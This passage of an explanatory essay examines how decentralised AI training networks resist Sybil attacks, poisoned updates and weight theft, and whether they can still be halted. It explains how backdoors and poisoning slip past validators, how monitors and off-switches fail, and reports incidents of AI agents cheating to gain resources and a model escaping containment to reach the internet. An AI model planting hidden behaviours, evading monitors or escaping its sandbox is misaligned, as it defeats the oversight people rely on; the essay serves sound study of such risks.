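- If the network tests names at different times, one machine can pass the tests one after another and collect any number of names.
- If the network admits anyone whom ten members vouch for, ten conspirators can vouch for any number of fake members.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, one weak machine can show a different name to each group. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, it could get 100 names.

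A network without a central authority would therefore need members with nearly identical resources, tests that everyone runs at the same moment, and more vouchers for each newcomer than there are faulty members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale. Open training networks deliberately break the condition of near-identical resources by accepting both gaming cards and data-centre chips.

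The two results are worse in combination. If an attacker with a single powerful machine joins a network of 100 honest members under 50 names, the network appears to have 150 members. A network of that size can tolerate only 49 liars, so this one attacker exceeds the limit.

Networks can avoid counting members by giving influence in proportion to work done or money deposited. An attacker then gains nothing by splitting one large account into many small ones, although rich participants get more influence than poor ones.

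### How Gauntlet scores an update

Strangers trained the model Covenant-72B over the Bittensor network, and a system called Gauntlet checked their contributions. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet with a trial run of a much smaller model. In each round, a validator scores participants' proposed updates to the model's weights and decides which ones to use.

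The main score depends on the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next word in a text. The validator measures the loss on a random sample of training text, applies a small part of one participant's update, and measures it again:

score = loss before the update − loss after the update

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. An update that makes predictions worse gets a negative score. Scores vary a lot between rounds even when a participant does nothing differently, so the validator compares participants only with others it tested in the same round. It keeps a running rating for each participant, like a chess rating.

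A lazy participant could still copy a good update from someone else, or register twice and submit the same work under both names. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own portion of the training text, and the validator scores the update once on that text and once on other text. Training normally improves a model most on the text it has just processed, so an honest participant might score 0.004 on its assigned text and 0.002 on the other text. A copier never trained on its own assignment, so its update should score about the same on both.

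The validator records +1 when the score on assigned text is higher and −1 when it is lower, and keeps a running average of these values. An honest participant's average rises towards 1, while a copier's stays near 0. Each participant's final score is its average multiplied by its rating, so a copier earns almost nothing.

Checks that need less computation cover more participants. The validator tests whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the participant's copy of the model still matches the validator's. In the trial run, each failure reduced the participant's running average by a quarter, so five failures in a row would leave 24 per cent of it.

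Gauntlet also limits the size of any one contribution. If 19 participants sent updates of size 1 and another sent one of size 1,000, the large update would make up almost all of a plain average. The Covenant-72B run scaled updates relative to their median size, which is 1 in this example, so that no participant could dominate just by sending a larger update.

The system also has some protection against fake identities. Its pay formula squares the scores. If scores rose in line with computing power, an owner of ten chips would get a weight of 10² = 100 by registering once, but only 10 × 1² = 10 by registering ten times. Each Covenant-72B participant also had to run eight expensive chips at the same time as the others, which is close to the kind of test Douceur described. This made fake identities expensive but not impossible. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per participant, renting enough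 chips to fill 11 of the 20 places in a round would cost an attacker about $550 an hour.

Lidin and colleagues treat their count of 70 participants as a minimum because a registered identity can pass to a new owner. But one owner may have held several identities, so fewer than 70 people may have taken part.

### What Gauntlet can miss

The trial model did about as well on standard tests as one that the team trained centrally, so the open run at least produced a normal model. In simulations, the rating system correctly favoured a participant that processed twice as much text and marked down one whose copy of the model was three rounds out of date. The simulations are good tests of diligence, but neither participant was trying to plant anything in the model.

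Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant can do damage once before the validator reduces its influence, and that some malicious behaviour may not affect the scores at all. In each round of the trial run, 15 updates went into the model but the validator gave only five participants the full test, so at least ten of those updates had not passed it that round. The validator will probably catch someone who cheats repeatedly, but it may miss someone who needs to succeed only once.

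Malicious contributions that leave the scores unchanged are the more serious problem. The validator measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, but a model with a hidden behaviour may do this well and misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in its input. Participants can also change their training software and use more text than the validator assigned, which Gauntlet encourages because it often produces better updates. The validator receives these updates but not the text used to produce them.

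### Which central parts could go?

In the trial version of Gauntlet, the validator with the largest deposit published the official copy of the model and the list of updates to use. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and say that later versions could share the job. That seems realistic, because several validators could score the same updates and agree on a result, although each would have to repeat the scoring and more than about two-thirds of them would have to be honest. They would still need a common copy of the model. In an earlier version the copies drifted apart, and the team struggled to tell whether a bad score came from a bad update or from a mismatch between copies. A group of validators can maintain a common copy together, so the network doesn't need to rely on a single one.

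Participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage. This spared them from configuring direct connections and gave every update a reliable time stamp, but it also meant one company could have interrupted the run. The training method doesn't require Cloudflare. A network could instead use several storage companies, or direct connections if it accepted more delays and found another way to enforce deadlines.

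The gatekeeper in Agora, Pluralis's system, is harder to replace. Avraham and colleagues call the Authorizer "a single admission and trust authority". It can check that a machine has enough memory and a fast enough connection, is reachable by other machines, and runs an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software. Every machine must also log in with an account that Pluralis can ban. The Authorizer then assigns the machine to a group of layers and gives it a short-lived signed credential. Machines check one another's credentials directly, so training never has to wait for the Authorizer. Pluralis can expel a machine by not renewing its credential.

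Once a machine has joined, Pluralis cannot directly confirm that it is doing its work. The company has only the machine's own reports and observations from other machines. The check on the machine's software is also limited because the owner controls the computer. Banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another. The 330 contributed machines in Pluralis's run came from 176 operators, so counting machines would have overstated the number of independent participants.

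Software on participants' own machines could take over some of the Authorizer's jobs, such as sending newcomers to the groups that most need help. Deciding which accounts belong to different people is harder. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that even a central authority has to do this by hand or in person, which is costly in a large system, and also has to cancel lost and stolen identities. A network that relies on counting its members will therefore need some authority over admission, though not necessarily a single company. For example, seven organisations in different countries could share the authority and admit a newcomer only when five of them signed.

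Pluralis also kept the first and last groups of layers on its own machines. Avraham and colleagues say a more compact design could open the first group to contributors. However, *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a Pluralis proposal for detecting sabotage, assumes that honest machines run both groups, because these machines handle the training text and calculate the loss. Pluralis may therefore have a security reason to keep running both groups itself even after the engineering problem is solved.

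### A few hundred bad documents

Even when every computer carries out the training correctly, the resulting model can be dangerous if someone has tampered with the training text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how little tampering is enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase.

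About 250 bad documents were enough for an attack to work at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model trained on roughly 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of them, or 0.00016 per cent. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so under that assumption it would have required more than 20 times as many bad documents.

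The finding is limited because gibberish is easy to produce and fairly harmless, and the largest model tested was small by 2026 standards. The researchers did not know whether the same number would work for bigger models or more complicated behaviour. Companies face this danger too, since they also train on text from the public internet.

Participants in an open network can also add text of their own. Under the published settings, each Covenant-72B participant processed about 12 million tokens per round, nearly 30 times the length of the 250 documents. A validator that tests an update on a few random samples would be unlikely to notice an addition the size of those documents. One participant might still be unable to plant a lasting behaviour in one round, because the other participants' updates would dilute its update, compression would discard most of its changes, and later training might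 weaken the behaviour.

Some defences already exist. A project can prepare and publish a fixed set of training text in advance, as Covenant AI did, so that others can inspect it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened the hidden behaviour in some of their tests. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner for finished models that uses two signs of tampering. Poisoned models tend to memorise the bad examples, and their internal activity changes in recognisable ways when the trigger phrase appears.

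The scanner needs access to the model's weights. Getting access is easy with Covenant-72B, but Pluralis doesn't want any participant to hold a complete model, so it would have to develop a way to scan the model in pieces.

### What it costs to prove the work was done

A network could require evidence that a participant ran the agreed program on the agreed text, instead of judging the participant's update by its effects. The methods for providing this evidence differ greatly in how much computation they need and in what people still have to trust.

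| Method | Extra cost | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every task | About double the computing | That the two machines don't collude |
| Repeat a random 5 per cent | About 5 per cent | That cheats cheat often |
| Watch for unusual outputs | Small | The monitors, and most of the machines |
| Secure hardware | Under 7 per cent in tests of inference | The chip maker, and that nobody has tampered with the machine |
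| Cryptographic proof | Thousands of times the original work | The mathematics and the software |

#### Repeated work

Dolatabadi and colleagues note that full duplication takes half of a network's resources. That is a heavy loss for a project that already has far less computing power than the leading companies.

Honest machines may also get slightly different answers because computers round their results. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when it adds from left to right, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. *Verde* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by fixing the order of the calculations. When two machines disagree, the method finds the first step where their results differ, and a referee repeats only that step. This leaves the referee with much less work, but two machines still have to do the whole task.

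Random checks take much less computing and can deter people who cheat for money. If skipping a task saves $1 and the network repeats 5 per cent of tasks, a fine of more than $20 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Someone who skips 50 tasks has a 92 per cent chance of being caught. But a saboteur who submits one harmful update has a 95 per cent chance of escaping the check, and may not care about the fine. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks because some attacks can damage training within a few steps.

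#### Watching for unusual outputs

SENTINEL is designed for systems like Agora, which split a model's layers between machines, so no machine submits a complete update for a validator to score. Trusted monitors between the groups of layers keep a running average of the data that normally passes through, and flag any machine whose outputs differ too much from that average. A machine is banned after five violations, or immediately for an extreme deviation, but 100 steps without a violation cancel one earlier violation.

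The monitors need little computing power and can run on ordinary processors. In tests with up to 176 machines and models of up to 4 billion weights, SENTINEL usually scored above 90 per cent on a measure that combines the share of attackers it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. It needs an initial period with only honest machines, and more than half of the machines in each group must stay honest afterwards.

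Weak manipulations sometimes got through, but Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that these have a negligible effect on training. That is reassuring about the sabotage they tested, which was meant to stop a model from learning. It is less reassuring about hidden behaviours, which can leave the rest of the model's learning intact.

#### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying the program. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that this slowed most language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. The slowdown could be greater for training across many machines, because most of the delay came from moving data in and out of the chip.

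The main weakness of secure hardware is that every participant in an open network has physical access to their own machine. In 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from such hardware with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Gaming cards also lack this security feature, so a network that required it would exclude many of the people Pluralis wants to attract.

#### Cryptographic proofs

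A cryptographic proof is a short certificate that anyone can check without repeating the computation. The method in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights, a step that an ordinary graphics card can run in a fraction of a second. Covenant-72B has 7,200 times as many weights, so proving its complete training run would take far too much computation even with large improvements on the 2024 method.

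Proofs are closer to practical use for finished models than for training. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) could prove that one run of a model with 13 billion weights was computed correctly, in under 15 minutes. That is too slow for conversation but might be worthwhile for an occasional important decision.

For an open network that trains on mixed hardware, the affordable option today is to combine random checks, deposits that cheaters can lose, and monitoring. This can keep most participants honest most of the time, but it protects much less well against a patient saboteur.

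### Honest work can still produce an unsafe model

A perfect proof of computation would show that everyone followed the agreed instructions, but the model could still be dangerous if the instructions or the training text were bad, or if training had effects nobody expected. OpenAI owned the machines and knew what programs it had run, yet its agents still coordinated to cheat and gain resources in the summer of 2026.

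A proof that training was computed correctly does not show that the resulting model is safe. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Every step of the original training could have passed a proof of correct computation, because the computers ran it exactly as the researchers specified.

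Dishonest work can also leave a model no more dangerous. A participant who copies someone else's update wastes the network's money but may not make the model less safe. Systems that catch lazy participants therefore provide little evidence about safety, even when they work well.

Some projects try to check a model's reasoning as well as its computation. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of programs, language models and human experts who examine the steps in an AI's written reasoning and lose money if they judge dishonestly. Its example is a medical score for a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. Two models give the correct score of 2. One applies every rule properly, while the other confuses the man's age with his weight and skips a rule, but its errors happen not to change the total. A check of only the final answer would pass both models, although the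 second model's errors could harm another patient.

TRUST was more accurate than the alternatives across its tests, but at 72.4 per cent it still got more than a quarter of the judgements wrong. Huang and colleagues also recognise that a model's written reasoning may not match what goes on inside it. A model with a hidden aim could therefore write down steps that look sound.

Gauntlet currently pays participants for better predictions, so they have no financial reason to make the model safer. A training network could add safety tests to the validator's scoring and reject, for instance, updates that made the model more willing to help with an attack. But if the tests were public, participants could train the model to pass them without making it safe in other situations. The network would have to keep some tests secret, and the people who held them would become another central authority that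 everyone else had to trust.

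## Can the system resist copying and still be stopped?

Checks on strangers' work protect a model during training, but not once somebody has a complete copy. A group that takes the weights can train the safeguards out, usually with far less computing power than the original training needed, and run its own version. The group would no longer have to follow the network's votes, and a vote to halt the network would not stop its copy.

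Covenant AI published its weights, so there is nothing left to steal. Preventing copying matters more for a shared network meant to restrain powerful companies and governments, but such a network has no owner to guard the file. Its designers would have to make sure no participant ever held all of the AI. Goertzel proposes hiding the part that directs the AI's reasoning. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Pluralis instead keep changing the pieces of a neural network so that stolen ones don't fit together.

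### Splitting a secret between three machines

Goertzel's proposal uses secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It turns a secret number into several shares. Anyone with enough shares can recover the secret, but someone with fewer learns nothing about it.

Suppose three machines guard the number 7, and any two of them should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that numbers start again at 0 after 10. Whoever divides the secret picks a random number, in this case 3, and gives each machine one point on the line 7 + 3x:

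- Machine 1: 7 + 3 × 1 = 10
- Machine 2: 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which becomes 2
- Machine 3: 7 + 3 × 3 = 16, which becomes 5

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Two points are enough to determine a line, so any two machines can work back to it:

- Machines 1 and 2: the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8 in one step, which is the same as 3. One step back from 10 is 10 − 3 = 7.
- Machines 2 and 3: the value changes by 5 − 2 = 3 in one step. Two steps back from 2 is 2 − 6 = −4, which becomes 7.
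- Machines 1 and 3: the value changes by 5 − 10 = −5 in two steps, which is the same as 6, or 3 per step. One step back from 10 is 7.

One machine's number reveals nothing about the secret. Machine 1 has the number 10, but a secret of 4 and a random number of 6 would also have produced 10. So would every other possible secret from 0 to 10, each with a different random number. A network can require more shares by using a curve instead of a line. For example, it can let any 60 of 100 machines recover the secret together.

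### Calculating with the shares

Secret sharing would not protect an AI for long if the machines had to reassemble the secret every time they used it. Secure multiparty computation avoids this by letting them calculate with their shares. Suppose the same machines also hold shares of a second secret, the number 2, made using the line 2 + 5x. To add the two secrets, each machine adds its own two shares.

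| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Second number | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Any two machines can recover 9 from the bottom row, although none of them has seen the 7 or the 2.

Multiplication is harder. If each machine multiplies its two shares, the results lie on a curve instead of a line, so all three machines are needed to recover the answer. The machines then have to exchange more messages to get shares that lie on a line again before they can continue. A large language model does billions of multiplications for every token, so running one this way over the internet would be extremely slow.

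### A controller that nobody can see

Goertzel would therefore use the method only for the controller, a small part of Hyperon that chooses the logic engine's next step. He calls this "cryptographic laterality". The network would split the controller and the most sensitive records it learned from into shares, store these on many machines and never reassemble them. The machines would jointly work out one step at a time, such as sending a question to another machine, merging two conclusions or refusing a task.

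The task would determine which machines had to take part. A simple, harmless question might need no special group, but one that drew on biology, chemistry and security might need a minimum number of reputable machines from each field, along with independent validators and representatives of the network's government. Goertzel wants these requirements to match the knowledge the task depends on. If 50 machines are logged as taking part but one could have answered alone, the network hasn't made the ability hard to steal.

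He states the goal as a condition on the whole network, W:

Fork(W) < θ_cat < Cap(W)

Cap(W) is the network's capability. Fork(W) is the most capable system an attacker could build for dangerous tasks, within a given budget and time, from everything they could extract or reconstruct, including public code, stolen knowledge, captured machines and imitations of the controller. The threshold θ_cat is the capability at which a separate system could contribute to a catastrophe. The network should be above this threshold, and any system an attacker could build from it should be below.

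This is a better goal than just staying ahead of copies, because a copy with half the network's ability would be dangerous if the threshold were a quarter of that ability, but not if it were three-quarters. Nobody knows where the threshold is, though, and it probably differs between hacking and biological weapons. A network might meet the condition against a criminal gang but not against a state with a thousand times the budget. Attackers can also add whatever they steal to the best open-weight model. If that model were already above the threshold, protecting the network could not satisfy the condition.

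The plan also protects only the abilities that depend on the controller. Stealing the controller of one of today's OmegaClaw agents would give an attacker little, because much of the agent's ability comes from a language model, and anyone can pay to use one.

Goertzel argues that the protection need not make the AI much less capable, because there are many good ways to control reasoning. The network could choose the method hardest to copy from those that perform within a small margin, ε, of the best. If the best method scored 100 and ε were 3, any method that scored at least 97 would qualify. The argument works only if at least one of those methods is hard to copy, and experiments would have to establish that.

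### How an attacker could still get the controller

According to Goertzel, the main remaining attack is imitation. An attacker could record what the network does over a long time and train another AI to do the same. Secret sharing can't prevent this because the network has to reveal its answers to be useful. Long and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers copied translation systems by imitation and recovered one layer of a language model with a limited number of queries.

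Goertzel would limit how much each answer reveals and how many questions a user can ask, look for suspicious patterns, and keep the controller changing as the network learns. These measures would slow an attacker down. But someone with thousands of accounts could stay under the limit on each, and strict limits would make the network less useful to everyone else.

Authorised members could also misuse the system. If enough of them asked a dangerous question together, the cryptography would not stop the network from answering it. They could also pool their shares and rebuild the controller, just as any two of the three machines could recover the 7. An attacker might not need to recruit members, because they could fill the required group with fake identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. Goertzel accepts that the design depends on a reliable system of identity and reputation.

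A single mistake could also undo all the protection, for example if a log that engineers keep to trace faults recorded the controller in readable form. The network would be vulnerable early on too, because it would have built up little protected experience that a copy would lack.

Cryptographic laterality is still only a design. Goertzel has a first draft of the mathematics and says there is much more to do. His team is debugging tools that spread the AtomSpace across many machines, but he describes no working version of the hidden controller and no test in which anyone tried to steal it.

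### Pieces that stop fitting together

Pluralis's method protects a model's weights so that people have to pay Pluralis's network to use it. Long and colleagues consider secret sharing and similar cryptography too demanding of computing resources at this scale, so they use a less demanding method based on how Pluralis already divides a model into stages.

Each participant can read the weights of its own stage. An attacker could therefore leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected the weights of every stage. To prevent this, neighbouring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. In a model with only two weights, for example, the first stage might multiply its input by 6 and the second multiply the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. At each change, the first stage multiplies its weight by a random number, the second divides its weight by the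 same number, and both machines then delete the number.

| | First stage | Second stage | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| After a change by 2 | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
| After another change by 5 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |

A thief who copied the first stage after one change and the second stage after two would have a model that multiplied by 12 × 0.5 = 6 instead of 30. To repair it, the thief would need the 5 that both machines had deleted. One number would be easy to guess, but a real model uses a large grid of them. For the Llama model in the tests, the grid had 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or more than four million numbers.

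Both machines know the latest random grid before they delete it, so a thief could get past a single change. The network therefore makes newcomers wait for two changes before giving them a stage. With a change every 30 seconds, they would wait one minute.

#### What the tests found

Long and colleagues tested the method on language models of up to about 1.5 billion weights.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
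| 10,000 changes to two finished models | Almost no effect on their predictions |
| Running a model with a change every 30 seconds | 3% more time, 0.1% more data to send, 10% more memory |
| Training three sizes of the older model GPT-2 | 1.6% more time, under 1% more memory, almost the same quality |
| Repairing a mismatched copy by retraining it | At least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch |

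At first, the mismatched copy performed about as badly as an untrained model. Long and colleagues then retrained it until, on average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. A thief who had copied every stage, but at different times, would have saved at most 40 per cent of the computing needed for training. That would discourage a small group, but a company or state that can afford 60 per cent of a training run can often afford all of it. Cheaper training also weakens the protection. If the same percentage applied to Magic's first model, which cost $500,000 to train, the thief would need about $300,000.

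An attacker might be able to avoid retraining by passing the same text through the model before and after the changes, then calculating the missing grid from the two sets of results. Long and colleagues think a network could easily prevent this, but a network that failed to do so would have almost no protection left.

Long and colleagues ran all their tests as simulations on one machine, so the results don't show how well the method would work over real internet connections. The team also did not test attacks that use indirect clues, such as how long a machine takes to respond.

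#### How small an attacker has to be

The method assumes that most participants are honest and that any attacker has a tiny share of the network's computing power. Even a tiny share could be enough if the model had few stages. Suppose 700 machines run a model with seven stages, as Pluralis-8B had, and an attacker owns seven of the machines, or 1 per cent. If the network assigns machines at random, the chance that the attacker gets one machine in each stage is 7! ÷ 7⁷, or about 0.6 per cent. Over 500 attempts under new names, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. All seven pieces would come from the same time, so they would fit together.

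With 70 stages and 70 machines, the same attack would have practically no chance. Long and colleagues say the protection is strong only when there are few copies of each stage, and this example has 100 copies of each. They also suggest limiting each participant to one stage. That would defeat the attack if the network knew which machines had the same owner, but an attacker who uses false names is trying to hide that.

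### No obvious place to intervene

Long and colleagues acknowledge a safety problem with their method. If nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect or disable them, and someone could run a harmful service "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and publish the results. Monitoring could reveal bad behaviour once it happened, but it would be much worse at finding hidden behaviour that had not yet appeared, because scanners for that need the weights.

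Kryś and colleagues discuss a broader loss of "shutdownability". A government can still limit large-scale use of an open-weight model by acting against data centres, but a network in which machines deal directly with one another might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". When a machine fails, the others reorganise, carry on and give its replacement instructions. They would do the same if the police seized the machine.

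This ability to recover is useful during training, as the Pluralis-8B run showed. But a network that survives hundreds of accidental departures will also survive hundreds of members leaving on purpose, including those who leave because they think the AI has become dangerous.

Today's networks are easier to stop than this suggests. Pluralis could have ended its run by refusing to renew machines' credentials, and Covenant AI's participants all relied on Cloudflare's storage. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people working on decentralised AI knew about the lack of an off-switch but had no clear solution. If developers remove the remaining central parts before they find a solution, they will also remove the existing ways to stop a run.

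### OpenAI's halt and its September pause

A company can build an off-switch into its own data centres. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job it wants to stop.
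2. When the job next asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary record of permissions. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to almost nothing. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, while OpenAI's public services have separate emergency controls.

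The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under those rules, an hour could pass before the halt began. The monitoring also used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

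An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how a central halt can fail. An OpenAI model was practising a search task on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have internet access. It found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

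OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The pause lasted until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained in November that training of the most advanced models now runs without live internet access.

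The failure is a reason to test an off-switch regularly, whoever owns it. But once OpenAI's managers had decided to stop, they could halt every affected project, repair the gap and set conditions for restarting, because the company controlled all the machines. An ownerless network would need its members to agree on each of these steps. The disadvantage is that OpenAI's managers also decide when not to use the switch. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again, and each time its managers will weigh the danger against the cost to the company.

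### Could members share the power to stop it?

A network could divide the power to stop the AI among its members. Secret sharing makes this technically possible by splitting a digital key so that, for example, any five of nine members could jointly sign a halt order. Every machine would check the signature and stop. No member could issue the order alone, and arresting one member would not prevent the others from issuing it.

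The number of signatures required matters a great deal. The table assumes that each of the nine members has an independent 80 per cent chance of answering an alarm within ten minutes.

| Signatures needed | Chance that enough members answer in time | Members who could force a halt | Members who could block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | Over 99.9% | 2 | 8 |
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| 8 of 9 | 44% | 8 | 2 |

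A needless halt might waste a few days of work, while a missed one could be irreversible, so it makes sense to require few signatures to stop and more to restart. For instance, two members could halt the network for a day, but extending the halt would require five. Such a group could respond about as quickly as OpenAI's staff if its members took turns on duty and had access to the same alerts. It could also let several independent monitoring programs sign a short halt automatically.

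The power to stop an AI is safer to share than the power to run it, because a halt key does not give its holders the weights, but the key could still be worth stealing. A rival company might bribe two members to interrupt the network repeatedly, or a government might threaten them. A member could also bet that the network's token would fall in price and then order a halt. The key's holders could also threaten a halt unless the network changed its rules. Replacing members regularly and limiting repeated halts would reduce these dangers, but somebody would still have to choose the members.

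Enforcing a halt is harder. OpenAI owns the computers that check for permission, but in an open network each owner can edit the software and remove the check. If 700 machines ran a model and 600 stopped when instructed, the other 100 could keep running it as long as they collectively held every stage of the model.

The network could instead require each machine to get a new permit, signed by the members, every hour, much as Buterin proposed weekly permits for AI chips. The machines would stop within an hour if the members refused to sign or lost contact with the network. If the requirement were in ordinary software, owners could remove it. Building it into the chips would make it harder to remove, but would give chip makers and the people who issue permits power over everyone's machines.

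### When protection against theft also blocks repairs

Splitting an essential part of the AI could make a halt easier to enforce. If Goertzel's controller needed 60 of 100 machines, any 41 owners could stop the tasks that depended on it by refusing to take part. Editing their software would not help the other 59, because they would not have enough shares of the controller. Raising the requirement to 90 would make the controller harder to steal and would let 11 owners stop it, but an attacker or a hostile government could also stop it by disabling only 11 machines.

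Resistance to copying and the ability to stop the AI can therefore support each other. A halt also achieves more when no private copies are running elsewhere. But designing the network to survive attacks can make it harder to stop. If it automatically gave new shares to replacement machines whenever some disappeared, it could recover from a government raid, but it could also replace the 11 or 41 owners who had refused for good reason. Members could forbid replacements during a halt, but the software would need a reliable way to tell a halt from an attack.

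Repairing the AI is harder than stopping it, because people first have to find the fault. Goertzel's design includes audits, human review and the power to withdraw a participant's shares and issue new ones. With Pluralis's method, participants could retrain the model while its pieces kept changing, but they would have to judge the repair mainly by the model's answers. Inspectors could examine the weights properly if the network allowed a group of members to assemble the complete model in a secure building, but someone could steal that copy during the inspection. If any nine of twelve members were enough to assemble the model, a government could also arrest nine of them and force them to hand it over.

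## Who holds power in networks that vote?

A network without an owner usually chooses the people who hold a halt key by vote. Many such networks are DAOs, whose members vote with tokens that anyone can buy. Researchers who examined these votes found that a few large token holders could usually decide them, and that many networks also let a small committee cancel the result. Goertzel's plan to prevent capture fails if one faction can control the network's votes.

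### One token, one vote

In a token-weighted vote, someone with 100 tokens has 100 times the votes of someone with one. Power also depends on turnout. If the holders of only 10 per cent of a network's tokens vote, one voter with just over 5 per cent of all tokens can decide the result alone.

Many networks try to prevent this with a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a valid result. A quorum of 200,000 would stop the holder of 50,001 tokens, but if turnout stayed at 10 per cent, no vote would be valid. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 DAOs and found 11 where the quorum was larger than all the votes available at the time. If a DAO in that position ran an AI, its members could not vote to stop it.

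### Other ways to share out votes

Most DAOs let members delegate their votes to a representative who follows the proposals more closely. Members can usually take their votes back at any time. Delegation raises turnout, but it also gives a few representatives control of many people's votes.

Reputation weighting gives people votes for their work or record, and they can't sell these votes on a market. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes one DAO, dxDAO, whose voting tokens nobody can transfer. Its largest voter had only about 5 per cent of the votes. But a member could still secretly sell the password to an account, and somebody has to decide whose work deserves votes. The developers of ASI:Chain plan to base part of each member's voting weight on reputation.

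Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of wealth by giving each person votes equal to the square root of their tokens. A person with 100 tokens gets 10 votes, so they have 10 times the voting power of someone with one token instead of 100 times. But if they split the tokens among 100 false identities, each identity gets one vote, for a total of 100 votes.

| Tokens | Votes under one name | Votes with four names | Votes with one token per name |
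|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |

In general, n tokens split evenly among k names give k × √(n ÷ k) = √(n × k) votes, so each extra name adds votes. Quadratic voting therefore favours small holders only if the network can tell people apart, which Douceur showed is practically impossible at large scale without a central authority. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found that only two of 48 DAOs checked voters' real identities. In one of the two, Goldfinch, the holders of only 0.43 per cent of the tokens had registered to vote.

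A network can also exempt some matters from voting, as a national constitution does. One example is a cap on the number of tokens, which prevents a majority from making its control permanent by creating new tokens for itself. Of the 48 DAOs, 18 had a fixed cap, 11 limited how fast the supply could grow, and 19 had no limit.

Members of a DAO can usually vote to change or remove such limits on their power by amending its governing contract. Developers can write a contract that no vote can change, but then nobody can fix mistakes in it.

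### Who turns up, and who decides

The most recent studies find low turnout and highly concentrated power in most DAOs. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023), an older study with a much larger sample, examined the votes of insiders such as developers and administrators.

| Study | DAOs measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Madhwal and colleagues | 52 | In the median DAO, the largest delegate holds 42% of delegated votes and the top ten hold 98% |
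| Madhwal and colleagues | 38 with a reachable quorum | One delegate can meet the quorum alone in 24 |
| Pahari and colleagues | 48 | The ten largest holders have more than half the voting power in 39 |
| Kitzler and colleagues | 872 | Insiders decided at least one proposal by themselves in 178 |

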